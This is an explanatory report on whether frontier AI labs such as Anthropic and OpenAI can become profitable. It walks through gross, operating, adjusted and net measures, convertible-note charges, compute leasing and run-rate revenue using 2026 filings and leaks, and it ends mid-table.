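# Can frontier AI labs become profitable, and does their spending resemble the early cloud build-out?

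## What does it mean for an AI lab to be profitable?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, now owns. All of them spend heavily on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run the models, and investors disagree about whether they can earn that money back. Some of that disagreement is about what "profitable" means, because in the same six months a lab can make an operating loss, a profit on its own adjusted measure and a surplus of cash.

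OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies whose business is almost entirely selling access to AI models. Anthropic has traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, states that its founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and that a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI is still private and has moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First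 Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The other three labs are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising. xAI is part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. These parent companies can pay for training out of other earnings, and a better model may bring in money through extra searches or better-targeted ads without anyone buying the model. Whether Google DeepMind is profitable therefore depends on how much of Google's advertising revenue you credit to it, and there is no agreed way to decide that. Profitability has a much clearer meaning for OpenAI and Anthropic.

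Even those two depend on the giants. Google is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest compute suppliers. It also sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers while competing with those models.

### How a lab earns and what it spends

The simplest product is a subscription. Claude Pro costs $20 a month when paid monthly, and the plans for heavier users cost $100 or $200, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Because the fee is fixed while the lab's costs rise with each answer, a subscriber who uses the model all day can cost the lab more than the subscriber pays.

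Developers and larger businesses mostly pay by use. Their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the lab charges for each token (a fragment of a word) the model reads or writes. For every million tokens, Anthropic charges $2 when its Sonnet 5.5 model reads them and $10 when the model writes them. According to Sacra, usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. Usage can grow without new customers because an agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) may call the model many times to finish one job.

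Much of this business reaches the lab through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' software alongside their own computing services. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes this way. The cloud company keeps a share of each sale, and the lab's reported revenue depends on which company counts as the seller. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model and the marketplace keeps $20. If the lab counts as the seller, it books $100 of revenue and a $20 selling cost. If the cloud company does, the lab books $80. The profit in dollars is the same, but revenue is a quarter higher under the first method, and every percentage margin changes with it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), an analyst firm's note from before the public filing,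 criticised Anthropic for using the first method, which makes its headline revenue look larger than that of rivals that book only their own share.

Compute is the largest cost. A lab pays for training, or building a model, before the model brings in any revenue. The cost of inference, or running the finished model to answer users, rises with every request. Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI also spends heavily on compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* attributes close to half of OpenAI's total 2025 costs to payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and also an investor. OpenAI's accounts became public through journalists, not an SEC filing. The next largest costs are staff, whom the labs pay partly in shares, and sales.

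### The measures of profit

The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares an income statement to a set of stairs. Revenue is at the top, and each step down subtracts another kind of cost. Most common measures of profit are the amounts left after particular steps.

The first measure is **gross margin**, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of sales, which is what the company spent to produce the goods or services it sold. For a lab, the cost of sales is mostly inference. Training a new model isn't tied to a particular sale, so it is normally counted as research, which is subtracted later. Gross margin is the right measure for checking whether a lab loses money on each answer. If it is negative, every extra customer adds to the losses, whereas a lab with a positive margin might in principle outgrow them. To calculate it, an outsider needs to know how compute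 spending divides between training and inference. Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line covers more than serving customers, so Sacra warns that it does not establish a gross margin.

**Operating income** is revenue minus all running costs, including research, sales, administration and depreciation, but before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. **Depreciation** matters a great deal here because servers are expensive and wear out or become outdated within a few years. When a company buys a machine that should last five years, its accountants spread the price over those five years instead of charging it all to the year of purchase. Management estimates the machine's life, and a longer estimate makes each year's profit larger.

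**Adjusted operating income** is operating income with some costs left out, and each company chooses which. Anthropic omits pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts. There is a fair case for this, since no money leaves the company when it pays an engineer in shares, and a large grant can distort one quarter. The case against is that the engineer would want cash if the shares stopped coming, and that new shares leave existing owners with a smaller part of the company. A reader has to check what each company omits before comparing two adjusted figures.

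**Net income** is what remains after all deductions. For an ordinary small business, the deductions between operating profit and net income are small. In a worked example by SEC staff, a company with an operating profit of $375,000 subtracts $7,000 in interest and $77,000 in tax, leaving $291,000. For a fast-growing lab, these deductions can be enormous because of the way it raised money. Many investors in young companies buy convertible notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. Suppose a lab sells a note for $1 billion and the shares it would convert into are soon worth $3 billion. If the lab carries the note in its accounts at current value, it must record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no money and the loss arose because investors now value the company more highly.

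The stairs also leave out when cash moves, which a separate cash flow statement covers. That statement starts from net income and reverses the entries that involved no cash, such as depreciation, to get cash from operations. **Capital expenditure**, the cash a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers, appears further down as an investment. **Free cash flow** is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. US accounting rules do not define it, so companies calculate it differently, but in this simple form it comes closest to the money a business has left after paying for its equipment.

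Measures of profit differed widely for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The company had an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, a net loss of $80.7 billion (of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes and similar instruments) and $3.9 billion of cash from operations, according to figures Nolan took from the filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "Anthropic is profitable" and gave the cash flow as the reason. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that "our losses will continue". These statements do not conflict, because they concern different measures. Mowshowitz is right that the revaluation reveals almost nothing about the business. But cash from operations is a generous test because it excludes capital expenditure and the cost of paying staff in shares.

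### One set of servers, paid for in three ways

Whether a lab counts as profitable can depend as much on how it gets its compute as on how well it sells its models. A hypothetical lab needs servers that cost $10 billion and become worthless after five years. The servers bring in $3 billion a year in cash, and for simplicity the example ignores electricity, staff and tax.

If the lab buys the servers outright, it spends $10 billion in cash in the first year, all of it capital expenditure. The operating cost is one year's depreciation, $10 billion ÷ 5 = $2 billion.

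Or it might take a finance lease, which works much like buying on credit. A leasing company puts up the money and the lab keeps the servers for their whole life. At 6% interest, with equal payments at the end of each year, each payment is

$10 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $2.37 billion.

The lab depreciates the servers just as a buyer would, so its operating cost is again $2 billion. The first payment consists of $0.6 billion of interest and $1.77 billion of debt repayment. Under US rules, the interest reduces cash from operations and the repayment counts as financing, like repaying a bank loan, so neither is capital expenditure.

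Finally, the lab could rent by the year, for an assumed $2.5 billion a year. The rent is higher than the depreciation because it also has to cover the owner's financing and the risk that the lab will stop renting. All of the rent is an operating cost paid in cash.

| How the lab gets the servers | First-year operating cost | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for cash | $2.0bn | $10.0bn | −$7.0bn |
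| Takes a five-year finance lease | $2.0bn | $0 | +$2.4bn |
| Rents by the year | $2.5bn | $0 | +$0.5bn |

The machines and customers are the same in every row. The buyer and the lessee both report $1 billion of operating income, and the renter reports $0.5 billion. The lessee's free cash flow is $9.4 billion higher than the buyer's because the buyer deducts the full $10 billion in the first year, while the lessee deducts only $0.6 billion of interest. If an analyst also subtracts the $1.77 billion debt repayment, the lessee's free cash flow falls to about $0.6 billion, close to the renter's.

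The order reverses over time, because from the second year the buyer has nothing more to pay and collects the full $3 billion a year. Over the five years the buyer ends up with $5.0 billion, the lessee with $3.1 billion and the renter with $2.5 billion, though the buyer has also given up whatever the $10 billion would have earned elsewhere. The buyer's operating profit also depends on how long the servers are assumed to last. If they are obsolete after three years, depreciation rises to $3.3 billion a year and the profit becomes a loss.

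A company that rents servers can stop. If demand collapses after a year, the renter hands the servers back, while the lessee still owes four payments, about $9.5 billion in all, and the buyer owns machines that few people want. But the renter is exposed to changes in price. Before Anthropic's accounts were public, Fortune (2026) warned about the company that long leases and owned servers make costs predictable, while short leases can leave it exposed to someone else's pricing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic slipped back to an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company gave as one main reason $5.0 billion of short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

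Those multi-year contracts do not fit any row of the table. Much of what the labs sign is a purchase commitment, a contract to buy future capacity, some of which the lab must pay for whether or not it uses it. In the accounts this can look like renting, with no capital expenditure and no debt on the balance sheet. In its consequences it is closer to the lease, because the lab cannot simply walk away. According to figures from the news site The Information, cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, OpenAI had $46 million of capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 and about $665 billion of purchase commitments. Its capital expenditure alone therefore greatly understates its demand for hardware.

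So we can learn little from a lab's profit in any one half-year. The more useful question is whether the labs can earn more than they spend over several years, once they have to pay for the compute they have committed to buy. People who believe this is possible often also claim that cloud computing began the same way. Their model is Amazon Web Services (AWS), through which Amazon has rented out computing since 2006. Amazon built AWS on servers it bought or leased, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. To judge whether the early cloud is a fair guide to the labs, we need to compare operating income with operating income and cash with cash.

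## What do the labs' accounts show so far?

Anthropic is the only frontier lab that has published its own accounts. It filed them with the SEC on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Public information about OpenAI's finances comes from a leak and press reports. xAI's results appear only as part of SpaceX's, and Google and Meta publish no accounts for their labs. On this evidence, Anthropic came close to covering its running costs in 2026, while OpenAI's operating loss exceeded its revenue in both 2025 and early 2026.

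### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic had sales of $41 million in 2023. Sales rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they reached $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. Rijo notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited, as interim results in a share prospectus often are. That makes them a little less trustworthy than the yearly ones, although the company is legally liable for serious errors in either.

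Depending on the measure, the half-year result was a loss, a profit, a very large loss or a cash surplus. All four figures come from the same transactions, which is easiest to see by starting at revenue and working down.

Anthropic spent $16.98 billion on running the business. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or 55 cents of each dollar of revenue. The other $8.0 billion paid for everything else, including staff, sales and the cut that cloud marketplaces keep. The operating result was therefore

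$16.29 billion − $16.98 billion = −$0.69 billion.

The operating loss was $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025. Since then, revenue had grown about fourteenfold and the loss had shrunk by two-thirds.

The adjusted figure adds back share pay and non-cash charitable gifts, which together came to about $2.3 billion:

−$0.69 billion + $2.31 billion = $1.62 billion.

That is a margin of 10%.

Net income is where the figures become strange. Below the operating line Anthropic recorded a charge of $72.4 billion because its convertible notes had become more valuable. A further $7.7 billion or so came from the remaining items between operating income and net income, a category that covers interest, tax and other gains and losses on financing:

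−$0.69 billion − $72.4 billion − $7.7 billion ≈ −$80.7 billion.

The revaluation used no cash, so the cash flow statement adds it back. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash and the company spent $482 million on capital expenditure, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. In the first half of 2025, operations had used $1.5 billion.

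The cash surplus is also about $2.3 billion larger than the adjusted profit, and how long it can last depends partly on where that difference came from. Some of it will be depreciation, and some may be timing, because a company that collects from customers before it pays its suppliers builds up cash while it grows and loses that benefit when growth slows. Interest is probably part of it too. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion after it raised $65 billion in late May, which suggests it held about $57 billion before then. At an assumed 4% a year, $57 billion earns about $1.1 billion in six months. That part of the surplus would have come from holding investors' money rather than from selling models.

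Capital expenditure is also unlikely to stay this low. Anthropic has so far rented nearly all of its compute, but Tully reports that the company has begun to buy chips for some data centres that other companies will operate. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost, so free cash flow will look worse as this equipment arrives, even if the underlying business is improving.

### The charge on the convertible notes

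The $72.4 billion charge is more than four times the half-year's revenue. It is the same kind of loss as in the earlier example, where a lab recorded a $2 billion loss on a $1 billion note once the shares behind it were worth $3 billion. The example did not cover the note's conversion, which more than cancels the loss.

At that point the investor gives up the note and receives shares, the $3 billion debt disappears, and the lab's shareholders' equity (what it owns minus what it owes) rises by $3 billion. Over the whole life of the note,

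−$2 billion + $3 billion = +$1 billion,

which is exactly the cash the investor put in. The loss stays in the company's history of net income, but it leaves no hole in its finances.

The charge reflects a real cost to earlier shareholders. The investor got $3 billion of shares for $1 billion. If the lab had waited and sold shares at the higher price, it could have raised the same money with a third as many, leaving existing owners with a larger part of the company. But an ordinary sale of shares at the early price would have diluted them just as much, and the accounts would have shown no loss. The $72.4 billion therefore reflects the type of contract Anthropic used to raise money and the rise in its value, and doesn't show whether Claude makes money.

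This also makes net income a poor guide to whether the business is improving. If Anthropic's value had fallen by half, the notes would have lost value too, and the company would have booked a gain, possibly enough to report a large net profit for a disastrous half-year.

The same effect probably explains most of Anthropic's $41.97 billion net loss for 2025, on revenue of only $4.6 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand. If so, it had used only about $10 billion in its whole existence, so the 2025 loss cannot have been mostly cash. He also argues that the notes had by then effectively become shares, since their holders were never going to ask for their money back instead.

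Anthropic's net loss reached $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Subtracting the first-half charge from that adjustment leaves roughly $22 billion for the third quarter, nearly all of that quarter's $23.3 billion net loss. The fourth quarter may bring another large charge, because the company's value rose again before it listed. The charges come from revaluing notes that convert into shares, so they will end once every note has converted.

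### Anthropic quarter by quarter

Anthropic's results improved sharply from the first quarter to the second, which the half-year totals don't show. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion and an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million. On its adjusted measure, the margin rose from −13% to 19%. The amended filing confirms the second-quarter profit, which the press had already reported. It also supports a leak from August, when Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that put second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion.

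Compute explains much of the change. Anthropic tracks its revenue divided by its compute costs, which it calls compute efficiency. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully, so it would have lost money even with no other costs. The first-quarter figures imply a ratio of about 1.4. In the second quarter, compute cost $5.6 billion and the ratio was 2.08.

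To make a profit, a lab needs a ratio of revenue to compute costs far enough above 1 to cover its other costs. In the second quarter, Anthropic's other costs were about $5.0 billion, or 43% of revenue. That left at most 57% for compute, so it needed a ratio of about 1.76 to break even, and its actual ratio was well above that. The test is fairly demanding because Anthropic's compute costs cover more than serving customers, so a lab can earn a healthy margin on each answer and still fail it.

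Anthropic's results worsened in the third quarter. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, extends its accounts to the end of September. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but operating costs rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The company made an operating profit in only one of the past seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or just under four cents for every dollar of revenue.

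Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss: the short-term compute, which cost $5.0 billion, and a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, which led to non-cash charges of $2.0 billion. The donation charges alone were more than three times the loss, and without them Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue. That is about the same margin as in the second quarter, although the second quarter may have included smaller charges of the same kind.

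The effect of the short-term compute is harder to measure, because the $5.0 billion is the whole bill and Anthropic would have paid something for the same capacity under a longer contract. If the short-term price was 13% above the long-term one, the extra cost was about $570 million, roughly equal to the loss. At a 50% premium, it would have been nearly $1.7 billion. The adjusted margin, which excludes the donations and share pay, gives another estimate. It fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and four points of $17 billion in revenue is about $700 million. The donations therefore contributed more to the reported loss, but the expensive compute is more relevant to judging the business.

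Anthropic says it paid that cost because demand outran the capacity it had ordered, and that cheaper long-term capacity will replace the short-term kind as it comes online. If so, the third-quarter cost should be temporary. But Anthropic must pay for much of the long-term capacity even if demand falls. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research quoted by MarketWatch, thinks Anthropic has used its capital efficiently so far, but that the coming quarters will test this as the company takes more direct control of its computing.

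Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Part of the slowdown came from the company's size, since a larger company has to add more dollars to grow at the same rate, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million. Without them it would have been about $6.0 billion, still less than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. He was working from an earlier Bloomberg report, which gave third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%. The amended filing shows $17.0 billion and 15%.

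The filing also contains some evidence of how durable the revenue is. At the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them had spent more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Rijo, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending, as a group, nine times as much. A rate of 130% would normally be very good for a young subscription business.

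But customers who pay by use can also cut their spending quickly. Nolan found in the original filing that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the operating loss for the same period. A lab that strictly enforces its policies may lose that much revenue, at least until other customers use the capacity.

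### The share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had given investors. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares began trading the next day and closed at just over $97, up 17%, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

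Anthropic's share sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) put the total at $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion before fees and existing shareholders received the rest. CBS News reported $81.3 billion on the first day of trading, but that figure left out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale bought under an option. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven sell computing capacity or make chips and other parts for it, so some of that money is likely to return to them as Anthropic pays for compute.

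Selling shares is financing, so none of the proceeds count towards profit or cash from operations. The sale mainly gave Anthropic more time. It already had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, counting an unused credit line, and the two sales added about $117.6 billion before fees. An operating loss of $567 million a quarter is trivial next to these sums, but the bills for the compute it has ordered are much larger, and substantial even by that measure.

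The price reflects how much growth investors expect. Annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, so buyers at $83 paid roughly 22 times annual revenue for a company slightly below break-even. Anthropic's prospectus, however, warns that the company cannot promise revenue "will continue to grow at all".

### OpenAI

OpenAI is older than Anthropic and was much larger until 2026. Its leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of about $21 billion. Its revenue was almost three times Anthropic's that year, but it spent roughly $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. If so, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned in revenue.

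The net loss was larger still, and published versions of it disagree. Press accounts of the leak give $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors gives $60.4 billion. They may draw the line in different places, for instance before or after a one-off gain, or with and without the part of the loss that belongs to outside owners. Taking the lower figure, the gap between the operating loss and the net loss is

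$38.5 billion − $20.9 billion ≈ $17.6 billion.

Ordinary interest cannot explain the $17.6 billion gap between OpenAI's operating and net losses, because at 6% a year it would require almost $300 billion of debt. Tax cannot explain it either, since a company with losses this large owes little or none. The likely cause is a revaluation like Anthropic's, because OpenAI has also raised money through contracts that convert into a share of the company. If so, OpenAI's net loss for 2025 exaggerates the weakness of its business, as Anthropic's does. Removing the revaluation would still leave OpenAI with a $21 billion operating loss, however, and unlike Anthropic, it could not turn that loss into a profit with the kind of accounting adjustments Anthropic uses.

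The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from press reports. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin near −122%. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a trading platform for private-company shares, repeats these figures, which imply an operating loss of about $7.0 billion. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of cash in the same three months. The other $3.3 billion of the loss would be costs that used no cash in the quarter, such as pay in shares and unpaid bills. Capital expenditure was only $46 million, so almost all the cash OpenAI burned went on running the company rather than on equipment.

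Costs per dollar of revenue give the fairest comparison between the labs. OpenAI spent about $2.22 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter, an improvement on 2025. Anthropic spent about $1.35 in the first quarter, 92 cents in the second and $1.03 in the third. Anthropic books the full price of marketplace sales as revenue, which makes its ratio look slightly better. If marketplaces handle half of all sales and keep a fifth of each, removing their cut from both revenue and costs would raise Anthropic's first-quarter figure to $1.39, still far below OpenAI's.

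A more likely reason is that the two companies serve different kinds of customers. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI covers the inference cost of their answers. Anthropic mostly avoids the cost of serving free users. It earns most of its revenue from developers and businesses that pay by use, so its revenue rises with its compute bill. OpenAI may still make money from its free users if it can sell them subscriptions or show them ads, as Google did with search.

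Press reports in December 2026 put OpenAI's cash burn for the whole year at $45 billion. This is the least reliable figure for either company, because OpenAI has published no accounts to check it against. If OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, it would have had to burn an average of about $13.8 billion in each of the other three, nearly four times as much. Large compute contracts may have begun to fall due during the year, or the total may include deposits and equipment that the quarterly figure left out. One of the two numbers may also be wrong. When OpenAI files its own S-1, the accounts should show which explanation is right.

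### xAI, Google and Meta

SpaceX owns xAI, so xAI's results have been part of a listed company's accounts since SpaceX went public in June 2026. US rules require a listed company to report on each of its main lines of business, but the company defines those lines according to how its managers run the business. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, so its revenue combines model sales with advertising and subscriptions on X, and its profit or loss is not that of the AI lab alone.

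SpaceX also supplies compute to Anthropic. According to Augment, SpaceX's S-1 disclosed what was then Anthropic's largest known contract. If SpaceX counts the rent as AI revenue, its AI business will look healthier whenever a rival lab rents more of its servers, regardless of demand for xAI's models. SpaceX has built data centres on a scale that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attempted with its own money, and Tully describes its capital expenditure as "mushrooming". Renting out capacity is good business for SpaceX, but it means that investors cannot use the company's results to judge whether training frontier models is profitable.

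Google and Meta publish even less about their labs. Alphabet reports separately on Google's advertising and other consumer services, its cloud business and its smaller ventures, but it counts the cost of developing its general AI models as a central cost and does not assign it to any of these businesses. Sales of those models appear in the cloud figures and, indirectly, in advertising. Meta reports separately on its apps and its virtual-reality business, and most of its AI spending is included with Facebook and Instagram. Both companies are very profitable overall, but neither publishes enough for outsiders to work out what its lab earns.

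The table gives the main figures and the kind of evidence behind each. An outside auditor has checked the figures in audited filings. Unaudited filings contain interim figures that companies publish under SEC rules. Figures marked "leak" come from accounts made public without the company's consent.

| Lab and period | Measure | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Revenue | $4.6bn | Audited filing |
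| Anthropic, 2025 | Net loss | $42.0bn | Audited filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Revenue | $16.3bn | Unaudited filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Operating loss | $0.7bn | Unaudited filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Adjusted operating income | $1.6bn | Unaudited filing, company's own measure |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Net loss | $80.7bn | Unaudited filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Cash from operations | $3.9bn | Unaudited filing |
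| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Capital expenditure | $0.5bn | Unaudited filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | $17.0bn | Unaudited filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Operating loss | $0.6bn | Unaudited filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Net loss | $23.3bn | Unaudited filing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Revenue | $13.1bn | Leak of audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Operating loss | About $21bn | Leak of audited accounts |
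| OpenAI, 2025 | Net loss | $38.5bn or $60.4bn | Leak; published versions disagree |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue | $5.7bn | Press report |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Operating loss | About $7.0bn | Calculated from a press report |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | Cash burned | $3.7bn | Press report |
| OpenAI, full year 2026 | Cash burned | $45bn | Press report |

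## How can outsiders judge a company that need not publish accounts?

OpenAI's main investors have presumably read its audited accounts for 2025, but the public saw them only because someone leaked them. US law does not oblige a private company to publish accounts, however large it is, so outsiders judge most AI labs from leaks, partners' accounts, and the figures the labs choose to announce. Anthropic's S-1 now lets outsiders check how well those sources worked.

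### Who has to publish

A US company must file regular reports with the SEC if it lists its shares on an exchange, sells shares to the public in a registered offering, or has too many shareholders. According to an SEC release on the shareholder rule, section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company must register within 120 days of the end of its financial year if, on the year's last day, it had more than $10 million of assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who were not accredited investors. An accredited investor is an institution or person the SEC considers wealthy or expert enough to do without the usual protections. Once registered, the company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter.

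For any sizeable company, the test therefore depends on the number of shareholders, and the count leaves out many people. Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, a law firm's guide, explains that the limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, and that staff who received shares as pay generally no longer count. A fund that pools money from hundreds of people usually counts as one holder, because only the fund's name is on the share register. A lab can therefore have thousands of employees who own shares, raise money from most of the world's large funds and still stay below the threshold.

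A company can also raise money without publishing accounts. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register any sale of shares unless an exemption applies. Large start-ups most often use an exemption in the SEC's Regulation D, which lets them raise unlimited sums from accredited investors while filing little more than Form D, a short notice that gives the size of the offering and names the company's leaders but includes no accounts. Investors can demand accounts as a condition of investing, but they normally promise to keep them secret. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round in May 2026 while its accounts were still confidential.

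A company can start the process of going public without showing outsiders its accounts, because it can send the SEC a draft S-1 in confidence. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so, and gave no financial figures. OpenAI followed on 8 June, according to the private-company data firm PitchBook (2026). According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the drafts must become public at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where a company pitches its shares. Anthropic's S-1 came out in late October, nearly five months after the draft. OpenAI's draft is still confidential.

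The published S-1 contains audited annual accounts, a long list of risks and copies of important contracts. SEC staff review it and can ask for changes, but they do not audit the accounts. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors rely instead on the auditor and on the company's fear of lawsuits.

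### Run-rate revenue

Until its S-1, Anthropic published mainly **run-rate revenue**, which is a short period's revenue multiplied up to a year. If the period is a month, the company multiplies by twelve. Suppose a lab takes in $100 million a month from January to November and $160 million in December, because one customer ran a large project before the holidays. The lab's revenue for the year is

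11 × $100 million + $160 million = $1.26 billion,

while its December run-rate is

12 × $160 million = $1.92 billion,

which is 52% higher. If the customer does not return, the next year's revenue will be about $1.2 billion. Subscription businesses made the measure popular, and it suits them, because most of next month's bills are known in advance. It suits Anthropic less well, since most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use.

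When a company is growing fast, its run-rate overstates revenue for the past year and can understate revenue for the next. The Information reported that Anthropic's monthly revenue had reached about $80 million by the end of 2024, a run-rate of $960 million. Anthropic later reported in its S-1 that its 2024 revenue was $386 million, so the run-rate was about two and a half times too high for that year. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, almost five times the run-rate.

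As far as the S-1 allows a check, Anthropic's run-rates were not inflated. Sacra puts the run-rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at $30 billion by the end of March 2026. If the run-rate rose steadily between those dates, it averaged $19.5 billion, which implies about $4.9 billion of revenue for the quarter, close to the $4.7 billion in the S-1. In the third quarter Anthropic earned about $5.65 billion a month, an annual rate of $67.8 billion, which is a little above the $65 billion run-rate that Sacra gives for July. The figures misled only readers who took them for a year's sales, since the $30 billion in March was more than six times the most Anthropic had ever earned in a calendar year.

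### Adjusted margins

Margins leaked before an offering tend to be adjusted ones, because companies show those to prospective investors. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that Anthropic expected a second-quarter operating profit excluding stock-based pay.

Anthropic's adjusted margins omit pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts, which can change a great deal from one quarter to the next. Multiplying the adjusted margins by revenue and subtracting operating income gives about $1.2 billion of omitted costs in the second quarter and $3.1 billion in the third. Between those quarters, the adjusted margin fell by only four points, while the operating margin fell by almost twelve, from 8% to −3%. There are decent reasons to ignore a large one-off donation charge, but an outsider with only the adjusted figures would not have known about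 it.

A company can also make one business look more profitable without adjusting its figures, by recording some of that business's costs elsewhere in the company. Google Cloud sells access to Google's Gemini models, and its profit margin has risen. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call the rise an illusion, because Alphabet records the cost of developing Gemini outside the cloud division. The central line in Alphabet's accounts, which is mainly shared AI research, grew from $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.4 billion a year later. Google Cloud does sell the models at a profit once they exist, so "illusion" is too strong, but its margin alone doesn't show whether the revenue covers the cost of building them.

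### Recording sales gross or net

A lab can book the full price of a marketplace sale as revenue, which accountants call gross recording, or only the part it keeps, which they call net recording. The choice raises some ratios and lowers others. In the hypothetical example below, a customer pays $100 and the cloud partner keeps 20%. The lab spends $50 on compute to serve the customer and $20 on everything else.

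| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
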